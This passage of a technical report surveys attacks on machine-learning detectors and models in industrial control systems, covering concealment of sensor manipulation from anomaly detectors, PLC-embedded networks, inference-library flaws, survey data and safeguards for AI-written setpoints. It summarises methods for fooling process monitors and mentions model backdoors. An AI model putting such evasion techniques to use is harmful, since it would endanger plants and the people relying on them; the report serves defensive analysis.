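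The recording also shows how quickly a detector can become outdated. During the four days of attacks, a water-conductivity sensor drifted outside the range of the training data even between attacks. Zizzo and colleagues therefore left out the chemical sensors and monitored only flows, levels, pumps and valves. This avoids many false alarms, but the detector cannot directly detect an attack on the chemical dosing.

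Erba and colleagues used two other data sources. WADI is a water-distribution test plant with three PLCs. They used 82 signals from it, recorded once a second over 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks. BATADAL is a simulated water network with 43 signals, recorded every 15 minutes over a simulated year.

### Results against the autoencoder

The attacker sits between the PLCs and the SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition), the central system that collects the plant's readings and passes them to the detector. While manipulating the process, the attacker sends false readings up this link. Erba and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them:

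- A replay attacker sends readings recorded at the same time of day on an earlier, quiet day.
- A white-box attacker has a copy of the detector. The attacker finds the reading with the largest error, tries other values from its normal range, and repeats this until the total falls below the threshold or the time runs out.
- A black-box attacker has no copy and asks the detector nothing, since a bad guess could raise an alarm. Instead, the attacker records normal traffic, trains another autoencoder on it, and passes the abnormal readings through this network, which pulls them towards normal.

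The table shows recall, the share of readings taken during an attack that the detector flags.

| Attacker | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All sensors, replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All sensors, white-box | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All sensors, black-box | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Sensors of one PLC, replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Sensors of one PLC, white-box | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Sensors of one PLC, black-box | 0.34 | 0.36 |

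For an attacker who controls every reading, replay works at least as well as the other methods, so machine learning is unnecessary. Learned attacks matter when the attacker controls only part of the plant. On WADI, the white-box attacker reduced recall to 0.12 by changing only 4 of the 82 signals.

Erba and colleagues conclude that replay backfires unless the attacker controls about 95% of the signals. But in their own BATADAL results, when the attacker controlled only the sensors of a single PLC, replay lowered recall from 0.60 to 0.36, almost as much as the new attacks did. As with the four flow meters, which sensors the attacker controls seems to matter as much as how many.

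The black-box attack is more worrying for a plant because it requires only time on the network. On WADI, 16 hours of normal traffic were enough to reduce recall to 0.24. With all the data, recall fell only to 0.31, so the outcome probably varies between training runs. Going by its layer sizes, the attacker's neural network for WADI has about 87,000 weights, which would take up 87 kB at 8 bits each. A microcontroller hidden in a cabinet could probably run the attack.

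Operators can notice an attack even when the detector's recall is low. WADI produces one reading a second, so an hour-long attack with a recall of 0.12 still causes about seven minutes of alarms. But the detector also flags about 1% of normal readings, or about 14 minutes a day, and operators might mistake the real alarms for false ones.

### A live test at WADI

Erba and colleagues also ran their detector on the working test plant, with 62 sensors read every 10 seconds. During seven hours without manipulation, it raised two false alarms of 10 minutes each, a rate of about seven a day. The researchers then manipulated pumps and valves in five ways, for between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the five manipulations when they were not concealed, but none when either the white-box or the black-box attack was used to hide them. The black-box method took about 5 milliseconds per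 reading, which is fast enough to keep up with the sensors.

The process and its disturbances were real, but the researchers simulated the falsified readings instead of breaking into the plant's network. In the live test, the attacker also controlled every sensor, and plain replay already works in that case. The results for attackers who control only a few sensors come entirely from recorded data.

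### Detectors that predict the next reading

Zizzo and colleagues attacked a detector that predicts each signal one step ahead from its recent history. The detector sums each signal's prediction errors over 10 steps and raises an alarm if any signal's total exceeds that signal's own threshold, which avoids the dilution that averaging causes. Their standard for success was also stricter, because the attack had to stay below every threshold throughout.

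The simplest method feeds the detector's predictions back to it as readings. The error on a falsified signal is then always zero, and the attacker needs only a copy of the detector. This method isn't designed to reduce the errors on the other signals, so a second method searches for false values that also keep those errors small. The search is difficult because the detector checks each false reading and also uses it to make its next prediction. Each improvement therefore changes the predictions that the false readings have to match, and in one case the best step was the opposite of the one the gradient indicated.

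Two pairs of the 36 attacks followed directly on each other, so Zizzo and colleagues counted 34.

| | Flow and level sensors only | With pump and valve states |
|---|---|---|
| Signals monitored | 12 | 26 |
| Attacks detected without concealment | 24 of 34 | 29 of 34 |
| Of these, completely hidden | 23 | 27 |
| Signals falsified, on average | 2.87 | 3.74 |
| Still hidden from a retrained detector | 18 of 23 | 15 of 27 |

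One attack meant to empty a tank disturbed four signals, but falsifying a single level sensor hid the whole attack. Replay needed 10.26 signals on average in the larger setting and failed to hide six attacks.

These attackers had the detector and its thresholds, and they could predict how the plant would behave during the attack, apart from random sensor noise. All the tests used recorded data. Zizzo and colleagues did not report compressing their detector, which was too large for a small device. Its four layers of 512 units have about 7.4 million weights, which would take up 7.4 MB even at 8 bits each.

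*Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) is one paper that continues this line of work. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) concerns "phantom state" attacks on intrusion detection and cites research on attacks against clock synchronization. Synchronization matters to any detector that compares sensors, because two accurate readings taken several seconds apart may contradict each other.

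### When the controller gets the same false readings

In both studies, the attacker could show the detector one set of readings while the PLC worked with another. Zizzo and colleagues describe earlier work in which the attacker lacked this advantage, so the same false readings had to deceive the detector and cause the physical damage. That attacker found no effective attack, even with full knowledge of the detector and of the plant's future states.

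The physical process makes the attack difficult. To make a tank overflow by deceiving the PLC, an attacker has to report a low water level while the inflow meter shows water entering, and a good detector would flag the contradiction. Sensor noise also helps the defender, and noise that the attacker couldn't predict caused all three attack failures in the table.

The physics of a process can also help an attacker. Many processes repeat daily, so an attacker can record normal data and replay it later. An attacker who listens to the traffic can also learn the same relationships that the detector learns, which is why the black-box attack works. A plant therefore gains more from connecting the detector and the PLC to the same wires than from keeping the detector's design secret.

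### Maintenance and inspection models

The maintenance and inspection cases that Chigullapally and colleagues collected include accuracy figures for normal use but not for attacks. The results from the water plants still suggest where such models would be weak. The pump's model relies on a single accelerometer, so it has no other measurement that could contradict a false vibration signal. If the supplier added bearing temperature and motor current, an attacker hiding a failing bearing would have to falsify three signals consistently. The model for the industrial press already uses five signals. It also predicts failures up to a month ahead, so an attacker might have to keep falsifying them for weeks.

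Inspection offers fewer such checks, because the condition of one casting is little help in predicting the next, and there is usually no second sensor to check the camera against. The foundry could weigh or X-ray a random sample of the castings that passed and compare the number of defects with what it normally finds. This would reveal a model that has started to let cracked parts through, but probably not an attack on a single part.

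Chigullapally and colleagues warn that if a large vision model cannot keep up with the production line, the plant may skip inspections and let defective products pass. At five castings a second, the model has 200 milliseconds to process each picture. An attacker who slowed it to 300 milliseconds per picture would leave a third of the castings unchecked.

### Neural networks in the PLC's own language

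A detector that runs inside the PLC gets its readings from the same inputs as the control program. *ICSML* (Doumanidis, Rajput and Maniatakos, 2022) presents a framework for running such detectors, written in Structured Text, a standard PLC programming language. It needs no extra hardware or support from the controller's maker. Structured Text is poorly suited to this task because it cannot reserve memory while the program runs and normally copies any array passed between routines, so a large layer can overflow a PLC with 4 MB of memory. ICSML fixes all sizes in advance and passes memory addresses instead of copies.

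The controllers that Doumanidis and colleagues list have between 2 kB and several gigabytes of memory, so some are too small to hold a useful network. Speed is also a limit, as TensorFlow Lite ran an equivalent network about 29 times as fast as ICSML did on the same small computer, partly because PLC compilers optimise for predictable timing rather than speed.

Compression can reduce a model's memory use and running time, though pruning alone has little effect. Using 8-bit numbers for a layer with 512 inputs and 512 units reduced its memory from 1.05 MB to 266 kB and its running time by 60%. The next table shows how long the multiplications and additions take in a layer with 784 inputs and 512 units on a WAGO controller with a 600 MHz processor.

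| | 32-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 52.1 ms | 36.4 ms |
| All weights set to zero | 47.6 ms | 35.7 ms |
| With a check that skips zero weights | 50.8 ms | 20.9 ms |

Setting every weight to zero barely saves time, because the PLC multiplies by zero like any other number. Adding a check that skips zero weights saves time only at 8 bits. Doumanidis and colleagues also tried skipping zero inputs, but this slowed the 8-bit layer to 34.2 ms. That version is open to slowdown attacks, because its running time depends on the input readings.

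None of these layers fits into a 10-millisecond cycle, but ICSML can spread a calculation over several cycles. A small image network running in 90-millisecond cycles took 13 cycles, or 1.17 seconds, to produce its result. At the 8-bit speed in the table, a network with 250,000 weights, like the pump's, would need about 23 milliseconds. A PLC with 2 milliseconds free in each 10-millisecond cycle would finish it in 12 cycles, or 120 milliseconds.

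### A simulated desalination plant with a real PLC

Doumanidis and colleagues tested a detector on a simulated desalination plant. Earlier work had checked the simulation against data from a plant in Saudi Arabia. A real PLC controlled the simulated steam flow in 100-millisecond cycles. The detector was a small network with about 28,000 weights. It received the last 20 seconds of two readings, the brine temperature and the flow of fresh water, and classified them as normal or under attack. The researchers collected almost 23 hours of data, about half of them during seven kinds of attack. They trained the network on 72% of the data and kept the rest for validation and testing.

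The network classified 93.68% of the 20-second windows correctly. In one published run, with attack settings that were not in the training data, it raised the alarm after 5 seconds. The control task ran as before, and the average flow of fresh water was 19.18 tons a minute with and without the detector. Going by the times in the table, the network would take about 4 milliseconds on the WAGO controller, which is about 4% of a 100-millisecond cycle but 40% of a 10-millisecond cycle.

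The PLC classifies ten windows a second, so an error rate of 6.32% means about 38 misclassifications a minute. If the errors fall evenly on normal and attacked operation, the control program has to wait for several matching results before it reacts. Doumanidis and colleagues observed that gradual attacks took longer to detect. An attacker who knew this would attack gradually, but the researchers didn't test an attacker who adapts to the detector.

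A detector running inside the PLC doesn't receive its data over the link that Erba and colleagues exploited, but its alarm still has to reach the operators over the same network. An attacker between the PLC and the SCADA system could block the alarm, unless the PLC also responds by itself or switches on a warning light through its own outputs. An attacker who can rewrite the control program can also remove the detector. ICSML loads its weights from separate files, which need the same protection as the program.

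### Later work on learning inside PLCs

Zamora-Arranz, Garcia-Bringas and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging programmable logic controllers for machine learning applications in industrial setups*, programmed four learning methods on a Siemens S7-1516 controller, including a neural network and k-nearest neighbours. They tested the simplest, linear regression, on a laboratory model of an industrial 3D printer's heating. They point out that factories still use much older Siemens controllers, some decades old, which engineers can reprogram but not easily replace.

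They also reviewed earlier attempts to train models on the PLC itself and found that none fully described its set-up. Training on the PLC would let someone who can falsify the readings change the model permanently. If the model uses k-nearest neighbours, anyone who copies the program also gets part of the plant's operating history, because the method compares each new reading with stored examples.

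Edge Impulse's *AI for Industrial Control Systems* states that any model built with the company's software can run on a PLC, and gives anomaly detection on an Arduino Opta as an example.

### Compressed intrusion detectors

Other detectors monitor network traffic instead of the process. In *Reliable Federated TinyML Deployment for IoT Security*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) compressed such a model for small devices with pruning, distillation and 8-bit quantization. This reduced its size from 780 kB to 63.5 kB and its running time from 1.89 to 0.48 milliseconds. Recall on attacks rose from 46.7% to 93.85%.

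Recall doubled between Park and colleagues' baseline and their compressed model, but they explain that the gain came from a better training schedule, which they introduced before compression. The baseline's reported F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 84.1% is hard to reconcile with its recall. The baseline missed more than half of all attacks, and at that recall its F1 score on attacks could not exceed 64%, even with no false alarms. The 84.1% may be an average over attacks and normal traffic, or come from a different run.

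Stronger compression reduced accuracy. A 38 kB version reached an F1 score of 97.6%, while two 14 kB versions reached 77.6% and 86.7%. The better of the two was trained with simulated rounding.

The study doesn't show how the detector would perform against an attacker who adapts. The introduction announces a test with FGSM, but the paper reports no result from one and defers stronger attacks to future work. The paper also attributes the shorter running time to ESP32-class hardware, though measurements on an ESP32 microcontroller are still to be done. The traffic came from CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset recorded on an ordinary computer network, not an industrial one.

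Testing on real hardware is feasible. *Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search for Encrypted Traffic Classification on Resource-Constrained Devices* (2025) describes an 8-bit traffic classifier. Its developers timed it on real microcontrollers over 1,000 runs per device and measured its energy use.

### What 8 bits might change

None of these studies tested attacks on a compressed detector using both industrial data and the hardware that would run the detector. Erba et al. and Zizzo et al. used adaptive attackers but did not report compressing their models. Doumanidis et al. had a real PLC, but they quantized a layer from a network that reads handwritten digits, not from the desalination detector.

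Most of the concealment attacks would probably still work after the detector is converted to 8-bit weights. More than half of Zizzo and colleagues' attacks still worked after they retrained the detector from scratch, and rounding the weights to 8 bits normally changes a model much less than retraining does. Some attacks might fail, because the search for an attack stops once the errors are at 90% or 95% of the threshold, and a small shift from rounding could push them over it.

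The threshold may be a bigger problem. A tank level between 0 and 1,000 millimetres, stored in 8 bits, moves in steps of about 4 millimetres, so an autoencoder with 8-bit outputs reconstructs even a normal level with an error of up to 2 millimetres. If engineers keep the threshold from the full-precision model, false alarms may become more frequent, but raising it to prevent them lets an attacker cause larger deviations without being detected. Engineers should at least recalculate the threshold on the deployed model and then repeat the concealment attacks against it. They can do both with the plant's own recordings, without disturbing the process.

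## Surveys, vulnerability records and incidents in working plants

Experiments can show that an attack works, but not how many plants run a model worth attacking or whether anyone has attacked one. Evidence on those questions comes from surveys, public records of software flaws and reports of break-ins, and it is much thinner than the laboratory evidence.

### Adoption and write access

The SANS Institute, a US security training organization, surveyed industrial organizations about AI in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), 37% had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimization or process control. Of the operational deployments, 26% had write access to the controls, usually through the cloud, and another 26% of respondents didn't know whether theirs did.

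Write access largely determines how much harm a wrong answer can do. A model that writes setpoints can change a pump's speed, while one that only raises maintenance alarms cannot. If the 26% applies to every organization that deploys or pilots AI, about 10% of the sample had a system that can write to the controls (0.37 × 0.26). The share rises to 19% if every unsure respondent also had one. Both figures would be lower if "operational" excludes pilots.

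One company supplies the AI platform, another hosts it in the cloud and a third makes the control equipment, and nobody documents whether the combined system can send commands. SANS recommends checking AI-generated setpoints before they reach the controller.

These figures don't show how many of the models are compressed or run beside the machine. A cloud service that optimizes production counts the same as a neural network on a microcontroller. But a waterworks that buys a finished vibration sensor may not know that the sensor contains a neural network, and would then report no AI.

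### How far to trust the surveys

SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), the page that announces the survey, doesn't give the number of respondents. It lists one sponsor and, as co-presenter, a product marketing director from OPSWAT, a security vendor. SANS Institute's *2026 ICS Focused Sponsorship Opportunities*, a brochure for such programmes, promises sponsors direct access to decision makers. A company that sells protection against AI-enabled attacks benefits when a survey finds many of them, though none of this means that a sponsor shaped the questions.

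The missing sample size matters most for the figures on write access, because only organizations with AI could answer that question. SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) describes an earlier SANS survey with just over 330 respondents. If the AI survey had as many, the 37% with AI would be about 122 organizations, and the 26% figure for write access would have a margin of error of about ±8 points, even with random sampling.

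The survey's respondents probably don't represent industry as a whole, because people choose whether to answer, and someone whose plant uses AI has more reason to answer a survey about AI threats. A larger sample wouldn't correct that. The survey is good evidence that some plants let AI write to their controls and that some don't know whether they do, but it doesn't reliably measure how common either situation is across industry.

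Respondents may also be unable to observe what they report. In the AI survey, 58% said they had seen adaptive malware designed to evade OT detection, but only 18% were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack. In a separate SANS survey of 696 practitioners, covered in Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026), 34% reported an OT incident of any kind in the past year. The samples differ, and some plants may have blocked the malware before it caused an incident, but some of the 58% may also have only suspected that they had seen such malware.

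Survey answers can depend on who responds. In the larger survey, every security leader who answered expected the plant to keep running through a complete compromise of its office IT. Only 15% of the practitioners said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without the central control system, and 40% didn't know. The two questions differ, and SANS warns that the group of leaders was small. Still, a manager and a control engineer at the same plant could easily disagree about whether an AI system has write access.

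Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that the share of industrial organizations reporting an incident rose from 22% to 34% in a year, and that reported theft of intellectual property rose from 6% to 31%. The number of respondents roughly doubled over the same period, so part of these increases may come from a change in who answered. The stolen property could include a plant's models, but the category is too broad to tell.

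In a survey, Takepoint Research asked more directly about protecting models, mainly those used for OT security, such as intrusion detectors. According to Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), just over a third of respondents had controls to protect AI tools and models from manipulation, adversarial inputs or supply-chain compromise. Only 7.6% said that testing had made them very confident in those controls. Only 11.9% had formally mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. Nozomi Networks and another security vendor sponsored the survey, and weak protection is good for their business. But respondents rarely understate their own precautions, so the share that has tested them is probably not much higher.

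### Flaws in the software that runs models

The inference library, which loads the model file and runs the network, reads each layer's size, the operations to perform and the location of the weights from that file. If the library doesn't check these entries, a malformed file can make it read or write the wrong part of memory, which an attacker can exploit without having to fool the network.

CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, has many entries of this kind. The four below cover the main possibilities, though newer entries exist.

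| Record | Software | Possible effect | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2020-15211 | TensorFlow Lite | Memory access outside a list | A malformed model file |
| CVE-2021-29591 | TensorFlow Lite | Endless loop or crash | A malformed model file |
| CVE-2024-27318 | The onnx package, which reads ONNX files | Access to files outside the model's folder | A malformed model file |
| CVE-2021-34372 | Nvidia's trusted operating system for Jetson | Data written past the end of reserved memory | The ability to run code on the device |

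The first flaw was in how TensorFlow Lite handled the value −1, which the file format uses to mark a missing optional input. The library also accepted −1 for compulsory inputs and outputs, and then used it as a position in a list. No such position exists, so it accessed memory beside the list. The attacker could reach only one fixed place relative to the list, but corrupting memory in this way can sometimes let an attacker run their own code.

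In the second case, the library didn't check whether a network's steps formed a loop. A file with such a loop could keep the processor busy forever. On a PLC that runs the model inside its control cycle, this would trip the watchdog and stop the machine, much like the slowdown attacks described earlier but without manipulated sensor readings.

The ONNX flaw affects the computer where an engineer converts the model. Large models can store their weights in separate files, and the model file contains the paths to them. The package accepted paths that led outside the model's folder, so a malicious model could make it load other files from the engineer's computer. The flaw bypassed the fix for an earlier one.

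Nothing in a model file can protect against the Jetson flaw, which was an error in calculating how much memory to reserve. If a program stores a size in 8 bits and adds 10 to 250, it gets 4 instead of 260, because 8 bits cannot hold a number above 255. If it then reserves 4 bytes and writes 260, it overwrites adjacent memory. The Jetson error involved larger numbers but worked the same way. An attacker who already had some access to the device could use it to gain more control, possibly including access to the protected area where some of the defences described earlier keep part of a model.

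Sensor readings alone don't trigger any of the four flaws. An attacker therefore can't exploit them by shaking the pump's bearing housing, but a supplier, or an intruder who can replace the model file, might be able to. The developers have fixed all four, but the fixes protect only devices that have been updated. Microcontrollers usually run TensorFlow Lite Micro, which manages memory differently and doesn't necessarily have the same flaws.

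### The ordinary way into a plant

Attackers have recently stopped controllers without exploiting a flaw in an inference library. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, warned water utilities in July 2026 that intruders were changing the passwords of internet-exposed PLCs to lock out operators, and changing network addresses to disconnect the devices. Some communities had to boil their water, and some utilities ran their plants by hand for extended periods. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI since 27 July. CISA later said that more than 100 exposed water systems were targeted that month, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). In the most common case, the PLC was connected directly to a cellular modem.

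Many more controllers are exposed in the same way. *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), by the internet-scanning company Censys, counts about 134,000 hosts running industrial control services in early 2026, about 4% more than in 2024. Around 70% are on consumer and mobile networks, often at unstaffed sites such as pump houses. Registration data for these networks may identify only the mobile operator, so a researcher who finds an exposed controller may not know whom to warn. Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) notes that more than 80% of the hosts also run an ordinary IT service such as a web server. An attacker may therefore not need to know any industrial protocol.

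The total depends heavily on the counting method. Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory identified 19.6 million exposed OT devices and services on 1.77 million internet addresses in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026). That is nearly 14 times as many addresses as the number of hosts Censys counted that year. The larger count includes many building-management systems and seems to cover everything seen during the year, while Censys gives an average. Censys also removed hosts it judged unlikely to be real industrial devices, according to its *state of the internet 2026 preview* (2026). Its figure is therefore more cautious, but still large compared with the number of known attacks. Neither count shows how many of the devices run a model.

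In August 2026, the NSA and four other US agencies warned of attackers who used AI-generated scripts to study Siemens PLCs in the United States. Smart Industry reported the warning under the headline *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*, but the advisory describes only reconnaissance and the development of attack tools. Siemens replied that the advisory contained no new vulnerabilities and concerned misconfigured or insecurely operated devices.

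Breaking into a plant's systems is often easier than causing the intended damage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) draws on a Kaspersky review of about forty industrial incidents from the second quarter of 2026, most of them phishing, backdoors in ordinary software and ransomware. In one of the exceptions, an intruder at an Israeli food producer set two valves in a refrigeration system to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide then flooded and destroyed the compressors. The attack required knowledge of refrigeration but no advanced software. In another case, malware was aimed at Israeli water plants, but an error in its code made it delete itself before doing anything.

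AI may reduce the skill that attackers need, but so far it hasn't removed the need for experts. In 2026, the security company Forescout used Anthropic's Claude to adapt an existing exploit from one PLC to a similar one. The adapted exploit worked, but only with extensive help from a researcher. The widely quoted cost of $535.74 and time of 8 hours 32 minutes cover only the final stage, and those hours were spread over several days. When the team tried to extend the exploit, the AI permanently disabled the controller. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have finished sooner and more cheaply without AI, and that attackers have easier options for now.

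### Why an attack on a model might go unrecognized

None of the accounts above mentions an attack on a machine-learning model, compressed or not, but such attacks may still have happened. Cyberattacks with physical effects are rare. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that Waterfall Security Solutions, a security vendor, counted 57 worldwide in 2025. If one in twenty such attacks were carried out through a model, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding no case among 57. If the share were one in a hundred, a year without a case would be more likely than not.

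A count like this also over-represents attacks that people notice. An operator who is locked out of a PLC knows it at once. If an attack makes a model classify a failing bearing as healthy and the pump breaks down, the maintenance team will probably blame wear, a bad sensor or a model that was never very good. Nobody calls a security investigator, so the case never enters an incident database.

Even when an incident is investigated, investigators may lack the data to reconstruct it. In SANS's 2025 survey, only 12.6% of organizations could see every stage of an attack on their control systems, and the largest gaps were near the controllers and process equipment, where the models in this report run. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) describes a break-in at a US utility in which responders could not confirm whether the attackers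 had moved towards the OT systems, because records from neighbouring networks were missing. Responders with such gaps would have little chance of finding out whether someone had replaced a 250 kB model file on a sensor.

Current guidance focuses on the control program. In July 2026, US agencies updated a joint advisory, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), to add advice on detecting malicious changes in the reusable code modules of certain PLC programs. These checks would not detect a replaced model, because replacing the model does not change the control program.

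Attackers have used this kind of concealment outside machine learning. The main parts of the sabotage program fast16 date from 2005, but researchers didn't describe it publicly until about two decades later. It corrupted the results of engineering simulations without touching any machinery. Like a backdoor that activates only on its trigger, it acted only when a calculation met particular conditions, and the engineers got wrong results with no sign of a fault. The case shows that a capable attacker has considered wrong answers worth the effort, and how long such an attack can escape public notice. It doesn't show that anyone has done the same to a neural network.

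### Distraction or real gap

One view is that concern about attacks on models distracts plants from weaknesses that attackers already exploit. A waterworks with a PLC on an open cellular modem gains more from disconnecting it than from scanning a vibration model for backdoors. Money and staff are also limited. In the SANS survey of 696 practitioners, 43% named budget as the main barrier to expanding their detection systems, and 68% said that losing one or two experienced employees would delay their response or create severe risk. Many ordinary security measures also protect the model. For example, blocking an attacker's network access to the device prevents them from replacing its model or forging its results over the network.

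The opposing view is that some attackers want damage to look like ordinary wear, and that a malicious model can reach all of a supplier's customers through a delivery channel they trust. In the SANS survey on AI, 30% of respondents named supply-chain compromise as an entry route, up from 21% in 2025, and 24% named removable media, up from 15%. A malicious model could arrive by either route, although the survey doesn't report any cases of this.

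The first view is right about the order of work at most plants. It is weakest on dishonest or compromised suppliers, because firewalls, passwords and closed ports do nothing against a harmful model that the plant installs itself. The second view's claim that such attacks leave no trace is too strong. They may leave none in the control program, but a replaced model differs from the approved file, and staff can measure by hand a bearing that the model classified as healthy. A backdoor in the approved file is harder to detect, since comparing files won't reveal it.

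A plant can postpone most of this if it only reads a model's alarms, but has less reason to wait if it lets the model write setpoints. For the 26% of respondents who didn't know whether their system allowed a model to write setpoints, finding out is an easy first step.

### Evidence that would decide the question

After an unexplained failure, investigators could start by copying the model, its quantization scales and its preparation code from the device. They could then compare these with the approved versions and run stored sensor readings through both. This requires a trusted reference file and recordings from before the failure, which many plants probably don't keep. Incident databases would need a field for the result, even when it is negative. Legal reporting duties could help, but only for failures that someone recognizes as security incidents.

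Routine checks would give a better estimate of how common tampering is. If researchers chose 300 devices at random and found every model identical to its approved file, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such devices carry an altered model. This wouldn't rule out backdoors that suppliers had built in. To find those, researchers would have to collect both the full-precision and the deployed models from many suppliers, repeat the conversions and test the converted models for hidden behaviour, although the available detectors miss some backdoors.

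Controlled attack exercises could test the distraction argument directly. A plant would give a skilled team a goal, such as hiding a failing bearing for a month, and let it choose how to attack a test installation. If the team still chose forged messages or stolen passwords after the plant had fixed its ordinary weaknesses, spending on model security could wait. If it attacked the model instead, that would suggest the model had become the easiest remaining target. Few plants are ready for such an exercise, since only 14% of the security leaders in the SANS survey reported any routine technical testing.

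## Connecting a model to an existing control system

The effect of a neural network's wrong answer depends on what is between the model's output and the actuator, which may be a person, a limit in the PLC's program, a separate safety system or nothing. The same error might waste a technician's afternoon in one plant and ruin a batch of parts in another.

### The Purdue levels

Engineers often describe a plant's network with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels, from the physical process at the bottom to the company's offices at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and eight other agencies, 2025) gives examples of AI at each level.

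| Level | Equipment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Detecting anomalies on the controller itself |
| 2 | Operators' screens and the SCADA system for one line | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Systems for the whole site, such as the store of past readings | Predicting maintenance, recommending settings |
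| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Planning work, analysing exported plant data |

Levels 0 to 3 typically use small predictive models, while levels 4 and 5 typically use large language models. The table lists level 0 mainly as a source of data, although the pump's vibration sensor runs its own model.

A model's level doesn't determine how much harm it can do. An optimizer at level 3 may write setpoints, while the pump's classifier at level 0 only raises an alarm. Engineers have to assess the potential harm by tracing the path from each model's output to the actuator.

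### Advice to an operator

In the most cautious arrangement, the model's output appears on a screen and the operator remains the safeguard. The operator reads the output, decides what to do and enters a command, and the PLC moves the actuator. CISA suggests training staff to check a model's output against their own senses or a different sensor. For example, if the model monitoring the pump indicates a failing bearing, a technician can hold a portable vibration meter against the housing before anyone orders a replacement.

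An operator's check of the model's recommendations helps only when the model makes one. If the model reports that a failing bearing is healthy, the operator has no recommendation to question. CISA's guidance has the same gap in its example of a fictional company considering a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early, but a generator failing without warning would usually be worse. A plant can reduce the risk of missed failures by continuing to measure its bearings by hand, say once a month, whatever the model reports.

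False alarms also weaken the safeguard. CISA advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a waterworks has 100 pumps, and each develops a failing bearing once every five years, for a total of 20 real faults a year. If the model raises one false alarm per pump every two months, it produces 600 a year. Even if the model catches every fault, only one alarm in 31 is real. Staff would reasonably stop responding quickly. An attacker who can provoke false alarms could therefore train operators to ignore the model before damaging anything.

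A model that only gives advice needs no connection back to the controllers, so the plant can let data flow in one direction only. CISA prefers designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI system, which gets no lasting access to the OT network. The strictest version is a data diode, a device whose hardware can transmit in only one direction. An attacker who took over the model's server behind a diode could display bad advice but could not send a command to a PLC. A push connection over an ordinary network is weaker, because replies still travel back through it. One-way flow also gives little protection when the model runs on the sensor or the PLC, because the model is then already inside the OT network.

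### Writing setpoints

A model that writes setpoints replaces the operator's manual entries. Its output travels to the PLC, often through a cloud service and the SCADA system, and the ordinary control loop then moves the actuator to reach the new setpoint. The existing safeguard is the control system's check on operators' entries.

Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS survey on AI threats, wants the same check applied to AI-generated setpoints, with several more checks between the AI and the controller, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device* (2026). The added checks would reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast values can change, flag any outside the normal operating range and require a person to approve safety-related changes.

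One example is an oven that cures the coating on metal parts at a setpoint of 180 °C. The PLC accepts values between 150 and 200 °C from the model and changes the setpoint by at most 1 °C a minute. If the model outputs 240 °C, the PLC rejects the value and the oven stays at 180 °C. If the model wrongly outputs 195 °C, the PLC accepts the value and raises the setpoint to it over 15 minutes. That temperature might discolour the coating, but the PLC doesn't prevent this because its limits are set to protect the oven, not the parts.

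Some limiters cut an excessive demand back to the nearest permitted value instead of rejecting it. Here that would set the oven to 200 °C, so rejecting the demand is safer.

The rate limit gives the operator time to react to the demand for 195 °C but doesn't block it. If the oven normally runs between 175 and 185 °C, and the PLC raises an alarm when the moving setpoint passes 185 °C, the operator has 10 minutes left. The operator gets the full 15 minutes if the PLC instead checks the demand against the normal range as soon as it arrives and raises the alarm then.

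An attacker who knows the limits can stay within them. The attacker could move the setpoint up and down about 14 times a day by demanding 150 and 200 °C in turn. The repeated heating and cooling might wear out the oven if its temperature can keep up with the setpoint. Limits on a single value also miss harmful combinations of settings. The oven might tolerate 195 °C with the conveyor at full speed but scorch the parts at half speed, so the PLC has to check the two settings together.

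NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has published a recommendation on admitting outside requests. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* lists the recommendation's steps as authentication and authorization, verification, mapping, acceptance, and verification of the mapping. Mapping presumably means translating the request into the plant's own signals. An old PLC may store 180 °C as 1,800 tenths of a degree, for example, so a mapping error could be serious.

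The procedure also tells the sender what became of a request without describing the plant's inner workings, but even a plain "accepted" or "refused" reveals something. An attacker could find the oven's upper limit to the nearest degree in about six requests by repeatedly halving the interval between 180 and 240 °C. Several refusals in a row should therefore raise an alarm.

Engineers also have to decide what happens when the PLC stops receiving setpoints from the model. If the connection fails after the PLC has accepted 195 °C, many PLC programs would keep that value. A timeout that returns the setpoint to 180 °C would avoid this and make it easier for staff to disconnect the model during an attack. Isolation planning is one of eight principles in separate guidance on OT connections from CISA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and others, according to GovWin's *Cybersecurity for Operational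 Technology Networks*.

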